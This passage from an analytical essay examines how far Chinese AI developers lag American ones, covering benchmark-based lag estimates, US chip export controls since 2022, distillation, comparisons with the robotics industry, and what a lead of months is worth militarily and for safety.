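| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months | Nine tests, two of them not public |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI reads them | April 2026 | 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
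| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months (4 in cyber) | Public and private tests |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch's index, preliminary |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis' index |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Expert judgement |

All of these except perhaps Zhang's compare released models, and the leading American companies hold some models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and its own staff had been using a version since February. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at 161, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3, and projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach 161 at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic's announcement. This forward-looking lag, the time a follower will need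 to reach today's frontier, is longer than the backward-looking lags in the table whenever the leader has just jumped ahead.

The American lead may have grown again this autumn. Bloomberg's 3% figure predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Astra did far better than Chinese models at steering robots. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed cited export controls, China's still immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). I would guess that the lag in released models was about six months in early December, but four or nine wouldn't surprise me.

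### Chip controls since 2022

| Date | What the United States did | What Chinese firms could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and machines for making advanced chips | The A800 and H800, the same processors with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Blocked the A800 and H800 | The much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Blocked high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | The H20, and memory bought earlier |
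| January 2025 | Announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries | Rented chips abroad (the Trump administration dropped the rule in May) |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed it again that summer for 15% of the revenue | The H20, though Beijing discouraged firms from buying it |
| December 2025 | Agreed to license sales of the H200 for 25% of the revenue | The H200, with a licence |
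| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Licensed chips, Chinese chips and whatever firms already had |

The first rule set limits on both a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. The 2023 rule dropped the link test and limited total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion, for a score of about 2,400, just under the limit.

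But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. A model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each word, so the H20 was much better at running models, though not at training them, than its rating suggested. The H200, which Washington agreed to license in December 2025, was a far bigger concession because it has the H100's full computing power and more memory. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed staff to approve those sales faster.

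The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in a data centre abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for chip factories to take orders from designers the United States hasn't approved.

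### Where Chinese developers get their compute

**Stockpiles.** DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, in about eight weeks on 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal to export to China when Nvidia sold them. The same run on H20s would have taken roughly 13,700 chips, without accounting for the difficulty of linking that many.

Epoch estimates that V4 Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3, or about what 6,000 H800s could do in eight weeks. GPT-5 used about seven times as much as V4 Pro, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. A large company can get 6,000 chips under almost any version of these controls. So the controls probably limit experiments, service to customers and much larger training runs more than they prevent single runs of the size Chinese companies do now.

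The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right, those chips could have supported more than twenty V4-sized training runs at once. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that in November 2026 American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips.

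**Huawei and SMIC.** Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The best Ascend at the time had about four fifths of an H100's computing power, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. Nvidia was selling millions of newer and faster chips a year. Kessler's estimate is now eighteen months old and came from an official defending the controls, so it may be too low for 2026. Huawei also had processors that a Chinese intermediary had apparently ordered for it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

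**Lithography.** Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and must line up with the one before, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from each machine and each wafer.

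**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. In 2025, two South Korean companies and one American one made nearly all of it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's parameters alone take up 2.8 trillion bytes, enough to fill 20 H200s or 30 H20s. If Huawei can't get enough memory, it can't sell finished chips, however many processors SMIC makes.

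Chinese AI chips can be awkward to use even when they are available. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that the chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

### How a company with less compute keeps up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It examines three ways a company with less compute might make up the difference. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than its rival, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

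Inventing better methods is one way to make up for a shortage of chips. The shortage gives researchers a reason to find savings, and DeepSeek has found several, including a way to cut the memory a model needs to generate text. But testing new methods also takes compute, and richer companies pay researchers more. Epoch therefore expects that if invention favours anyone, it will be the richer companies.

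Followers can also catch up by copying. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy followers too, especially since Chinese developers publish their models. Copying also takes time, because even a company that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

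Distillation is the most promising of the three. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the ability of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, to other models. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, far less than developing a frontier model costs.

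The savings from distillation are harder to establish. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from a hard American mathematics competition. Of two models trained on its answers, one nearly the same size as R1 solved 72.6%, and one about a twenty-fifth of the size solved 28.9%. On an easier set of problems, the smaller model still solved 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. The savings therefore look enormous on an easy test and modest on a hard one. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute but not a tenfold one. It also can't help with models that the leaders keep private.

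### Do the controls keep the gap open?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the main thing separating the two countries' developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of the controls, and quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI suggesting it may be widening.

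We can estimate how many months a tenfold gap is worth with the formula used for robot density. Let C be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and G the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows each year, counting both more chips and better methods. If ability depends only on effective compute, then

lag in years = ln(C) / ln(G)

Effective compute is growing tenfold a year, so a tenfold gap puts a follower 12 months behind. If copying and distillation cut the gap to threefold, the lag falls to just under six months, close to the result of the broad tests. Doubling the compute gap adds 3.6 months at this rate, but would add 7.6 months if growth slowed to threefold a year. So chip controls extend the lead only a little while AI is advancing fast, and by more if it slows down.

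Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chips and use compute more efficiently. There is good evidence of efficiency. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests. If Epoch's estimates are right, V4 also reached GPT-5's level with about a seventh of the training compute. But V4 came about eight and a half months later, and if everyone's methods improve threefold a year, that delay alone would cut the compute needed by more than half. The remaining saving of about threefold would come from ingenuity, copying and distillation, and only the ingenuity could be a response to the controls.

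The substitution argument depends on what limits Chinese chip output. If Huawei lacked customers, banning Nvidia's chips would help it a lot. But if Huawei can already sell everything SMIC makes, more demand produces few extra chips until SMIC gets better machines and Huawei gets more memory, both of which the United States restricts. In the short run these limits seem to matter more. Over ten years the extra money and experience could well matter more, but the controls have not been in place long enough to tell.

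### What a comparison without controls would need

Epoch's record of Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier data for comparison. The lag has mostly shrunk since 2024, but for much of that time Chinese developers were using chips they had bought legally or rented.

Measuring the effect of chip controls requires estimating how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The tenfold gap in spending overstates that effect, because much of the gap would exist anyway. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so it could not have matched Anthropic's spending even without the controls. Alibaba and ByteDance could have spent far more, and the controls probably limited them the most.

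The French company Mistral faced no chip controls and could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored that January with restricted chips. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Mistral had less money than the largest Chinese firms, but the comparison suggests that access to chips alone does not keep a follower close, and that domestic talent and money explain a good part of China's short lag.

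The November 2026 rule may be a better test than any so far, because it cuts off one source of compute on a known date. If it works as intended, over the next year or so Chinese developers that rented chips abroad should fall behind those that relied on chips at home. Checking this would require knowing which companies rented and how much, which they have strong reasons not to publish.

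## Does the robot record carry over to advanced AI?

Japan took up to 20 years to match the United States in making robots, whereas Chinese AI developers are only months behind in models. The robot record therefore can't be used to estimate the length of an AI lead. It is more useful as a guide to what followers find easy or hard to match.

### How easily followers can copy

The hard part of a reducer is making it, and a rival can't learn how by taking one apart. An AI model, by contrast, is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take a little over six hours to download on a gigabit connection. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that developers had made over 100,000 models from Alibaba's open Qwen family by March 2026.

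Companies that keep the model file private still sell the model's answers, and rivals can train on those. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so volume alone would not identify the fraudulent accounts.

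Customers can also switch AI models more easily than robots. A car maker wants to know how a welding robot will perform in its tenth year, but an office can try a different AI model in an afternoon.

All of this should make lags shorter in AI than in robots. Copying a model doesn't teach a developer how to train the next one, but Chinese developers already know how. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large open "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing by using only part of the network for each word. Leading models now commonly use this design.

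### Chips are more like gears

Hardware, however, could make catching up harder in AI than it was in robotics. Chinese factories could choose among robot arms from Japan, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so a handful of governments can cut a follower off from both.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If it grew by 50%, for example, Nvidia's would have to triple for the ratio to halve.

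Lithography machines and memory are also hard to make for much the same reasons as reducers. They all require extreme precision, long practice and consistent results. Chinese firms have been working on RV reducers for 10 to 20 years, with no export control on the reducers themselves, and still have only about a third of their home market. ASML's machines are far more complicated than reducers, although China is also spending far more to replace them. A lag of ten years or more in the best chipmaking tools would fit the robot record.

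Controls on finished chips are much easier to evade than controls on the machines that make them. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed about as much training compute as 6,000 older Nvidia chips could supply in eight weeks. The Soviet navy likewise needed only one cooperative supplier to get the machines it used to make propellers.

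### Customers at home

Chinese robot makers won their majority mostly by supplying new demand in a home market that now buys 59% of the world's industrial robots. Chinese AI developers have a much poorer home market. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on data centres and other AI investment in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion, but even then the American companies would have spent about 3.6 times as much.

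Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-5.2, although both scored the same on Artificial Analysis' index. Low prices attract users abroad but leave less money for chips, so Chinese customers' reluctance to pay should lengthen the country's lag in models.

Luong expects the reverse for AI in factories. China has the most factories and robots, and data from them could improve industrial models in ways that American developers can't easily copy. Chip controls do little to stop this, because a factory can run an open model on modest hardware. The argument is plausible but doesn't have enough evidence yet, since most of China's industrial robots repeat stored programs.

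### When the leader refuses to sell

Foreign robot makers sold freely to South Korea, and Korean robot makers are still behind after about 40 years, partly because Korean factories never had to buy Korean robots. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Nvidia needs a licence to sell its best chips there. Refusing to sell leaves Chinese users with worse products now, but it also gives Chinese makers the customers that Korean robot makers lacked.

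An opinion piece in The Daily Wire argues on these grounds that Anthropic's approach could speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and create a rival chip industry. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have added to the effort, since a Chinese cloud company that would have bought from Nvidia now has a strong reason to help Huawei fix its software. Refusing to sell the chips probably lengthens China's lag for the next few years and shortens it after that.

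### A faster frontier

EU robot density grows by about 6% a year, while the effective compute behind leading AI models grows about tenfold a year. The EU's robot density is 1.24 times China's, which puts China nearly four years behind. The same ratio in effective compute would put a follower about five weeks behind. A faster-moving frontier therefore shortens the follower's lag, as the Nelson-Phelps model predicts, even when the leader's AI model is much better.

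The exception is a follower that can't learn fast enough and drops out, as some calculator makers did. Its lag would keep growing. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Fifteen months later, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind. The two estimates used different methods, but nothing in them suggests that DeepSeek's lag was growing.

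### The case for a lasting lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments that a lead in AI could be decisive in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and fit perhaps a decade of progress in methods into a year. He thought a country one to three years ahead at that point might have as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He worried more about theft than about chips, because he thought American laboratories guarded their methods and models so poorly that China would steal them.

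In a Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, Amodei (2025) called for strong export controls on chips and saw a chance of "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Later that month he said he expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that a follower could hide a purchase of tens of thousands of chips but not millions, and that if China couldn't get millions, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

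He was less sure whether that situation would last, but thought that because AI can help make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

One of Amodei's shorter-term forecasts has not held up. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because the technique was new and cheap to scale, and that this would soon end. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index. Amodei could fairly answer that the US government never enforced the controls as he wanted, since it licensed exports of the H20 and H200 and did not restrict rented chips until November 2026.

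By May 2026 Anthropic was more confident. It argued that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead", and that stricter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. As its critics point out, Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, but we can check the figure without deciding what its motives are.

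Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, an elevenfold gap is worth

ln(11) / ln(10) = 1.04 years

or about 12 months. That is the bottom of Anthropic's range, and it assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing by copying. A lead of 24 months would require a hundredfold gap in effective compute, so American methods would also have to be about nine times as efficient as Chinese ones.

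Anthropic also expects progress to speed up. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year for both leader and follower, the elevenfold gap would amount to a lead of only about six months. Faster progress lengthens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does.

### Doubts about keeping a lead, or using it

Epoch AI expects little change in the gap for two or three years but is much less certain about the period after that, when China may make far better chips. This fits the robot record, in which followers in precision hardware usually needed more than a decade to catch up. Luong questions what Americans would be leading in, since they could keep the best model and still lose most of the world's users, and with them the power to set technical standards.

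Other critics accept that a lead is possible but question how useful it would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter, and how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise calls the argument for racing China to dominance misguided.

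*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, takes up the question of China's response. It argues that a state that saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Because each side can do this to the other, neither can safely rush for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

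If they are right, a long lead can be worth less than a short one. A rival six months behind has little reason to risk a war because it expects to have a similar model soon, while a rival that expects never to catch up has a much better reason.

The theory's weak point is whether a rival could detect a breakthrough in time. An enemy missile launch is visible from space, but a breakthrough in a training method may not be visible at all, and a leader can spread its work over many data centres. Sabotage that delayed the leader by only a few weeks would also reveal the attacker's methods. The theory is untested so far, and nuclear deterrence is an imperfect guide because a warhead's effects are much easier to predict than an AI model's.

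### Could AI research make a lead grow?

Robots have done little to design better robots. Fanuc uses robots to build robots, which saves labour, but engineers still do the design work. AI models already write much of the code for their successors, which is the best reason to think that leads in AI might differ from leads in robotics.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved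 its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the results as a sign that fully self-sustaining improvement might be less than a year away, though he called that a naive extrapolation.

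There are good reasons to be cautious about the estimate, which falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the scores. The index covers well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than deciding what to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

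By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. The lab released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so its research may have changed. "Major factor" is also a looser standard than a significant speed-up of the whole process. The safety report deserves more weight because it set out to assess the whole research process, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke in general terms. Four releases in five weeks are poor evidence of fast research,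 since they were variants of one generation that trade speed against depth.

Other tests also suggest partial automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026), Epoch's early answer was no. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in using AI for research, in which case both companies' findings could be right.

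Even a large speed-up doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. The gap in ability, measured in months of progress at the old pace, also starts at six. The table shows the lag and the ability gap after two years, depending on when the follower doubles its pace too.

| Follower doubles its pace | Lag in time | Gap in ability (months of progress at the old pace) |
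|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 months | 30 |
| Six months after the leader | 6 months | 12 |
| Three months after the leader | 4.5 months | 9 |
| At the same time | 3 months | 6 |

In the second row, the follower speeds up once its models are as good as the leader's were when the leader sped up. It follows the same path six months later, so the lag stays the same, but the gap in ability doubles because progress per month has doubled. In the third row, the follower ends up fewer months behind than when it started, but its models are further behind in ability.

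Self-improvement alone therefore produces the second row. A lead measured in time grows only if something stops the follower from speeding up as the leader did. Chinese developers can speed up early. Anthropic itself complains that they use American models as tools in their research, and they also have good open models. Leaders can slow them by keeping the best models private, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview.

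Compute is the more serious obstacle. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. Chinese developers now make up for part of their chip shortage with talented people, who would matter less if AI did most of the research. Epoch therefore expects that AI-driven research could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The first row shows what would happen if a chip shortage permanently held the follower to half the leader's pace. This is the strongest argument for chip controls, and it becomes stronger as AI does more of the research.

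The table assumes a single doubling. If the pace doubled again, a constant six-month lag would equal two years of progress at the old rate. But research could also run into diminishing returns. Sceptics of an "intelligence explosion", such as the futurist Ramez Naam in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), expect it to hit some limit. Slower progress at the frontier would give the follower time to close the gap in ability. METR's own tests can't yet settle this, and the capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

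### What a lead of months is worth to an army

Anthropic argues that a government with a new AI capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms could put it "onto the field in weeks, not years". That may be right for hacking, which needs only software and networks that already exist, but it is much less likely for anything that involves new equipment. The GAO reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version.

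What matters in the field is the lead in models plus any difference in how long each side takes to adopt them:

lead in the field = lag in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the United States were six months ahead in models, but its armed forces took three years to field a new capability and China's took two, China would field the equivalent capability six months before the United States. Differences of a year or more in how long armed forces take to do this are common, so a lead of several months in models can easily disappear. This applies Ding's argument about economies to armed forces.

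Britain used the first tanks in 1916 and had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but Germany made better use of tanks in 1940, and Japan and the United States overtook Britain in carriers. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains such cases by how much money an innovation takes and how much reorganisation it demands. AI software is cheap to copy once someone has made it, so reorganisation would be the main obstacle, and the country that makes the best models has no automatic advantage in reorganising. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles, so they aren't waiting for Chinese models to match the best American ones.

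A few months' lead matters most clearly in cyberattack and defence. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could have found and exploited many of the same flaws. The advantage of having the model first fades as users install the fixes, and it is worth little to a government that takes a year to update its systems.

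Some people expect a far larger advantage from AI that can speed up all military research. The gap in ability would then matter more than the lag in time, because a six-month lead could cover a whole generation of weapons designs if progress became fast enough. But the leader would still have to build the weapons in that time, and factories don't speed up as easily as software. China has the larger industrial base, which is why Amodei thought in 2025 that equal AI on both sides would favour China.

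The United States also had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin in 1948.

### What a lead of months is worth for safety

Safety teams need time more than they need a gap in ability. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make sure its models were safe. That would leave it 18 months ahead, while a country that started with a six-month lead would have none left.

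The leader gains the same total extra time for testing whether it slows down or stops until the follower catches up. If the leader drops to half its pace and the follower keeps going at full pace, a six-month lead lasts a year. In that year the leader makes six months' worth of progress, so it gains six extra months for testing. On this arithmetic, a leader acting alone can delay by at most the length of its lead without falling behind.

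*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress and argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The current American lead is too short to allow that delay, which helps explain why Amodei's plan ends with international coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with continued chip controls. Such limits would also slow the compounding that Anthropic expected to make the American lead durable, so the lead would depend more on the chip controls.

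Faster progress makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to check that the AI is under control, while making a lead more useful militarily. If both countries double their pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, and each model is a bigger step from the one before. Some tests can speed up because AI can run them, but others can't, such as watching how people use a model over several months.

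The leader may have more room than this arithmetic suggests, because the follower is partly copying. In the Nelson-Phelps model, a pure imitator never passes the leader, however slowly the leader moves, so if China only imitated, the United States could slow down alone without being overtaken. Chinese developers also innovate, but if half of their progress depended on American models and methods, an American slowdown would eventually slow them too. *America First*, a 2026 essay on whether the United States could pace AI by itself, points out that the supposed need for a global agreement rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

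Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on America's, but American companies are creating a partial test by keeping some of their strongest models private. If Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate without being able to query those models or read about them, an American slowdown would erode the lead about as fast as the simple arithmetic predicts. If they stall, the United States could slow down for more than six months without losing its lead.
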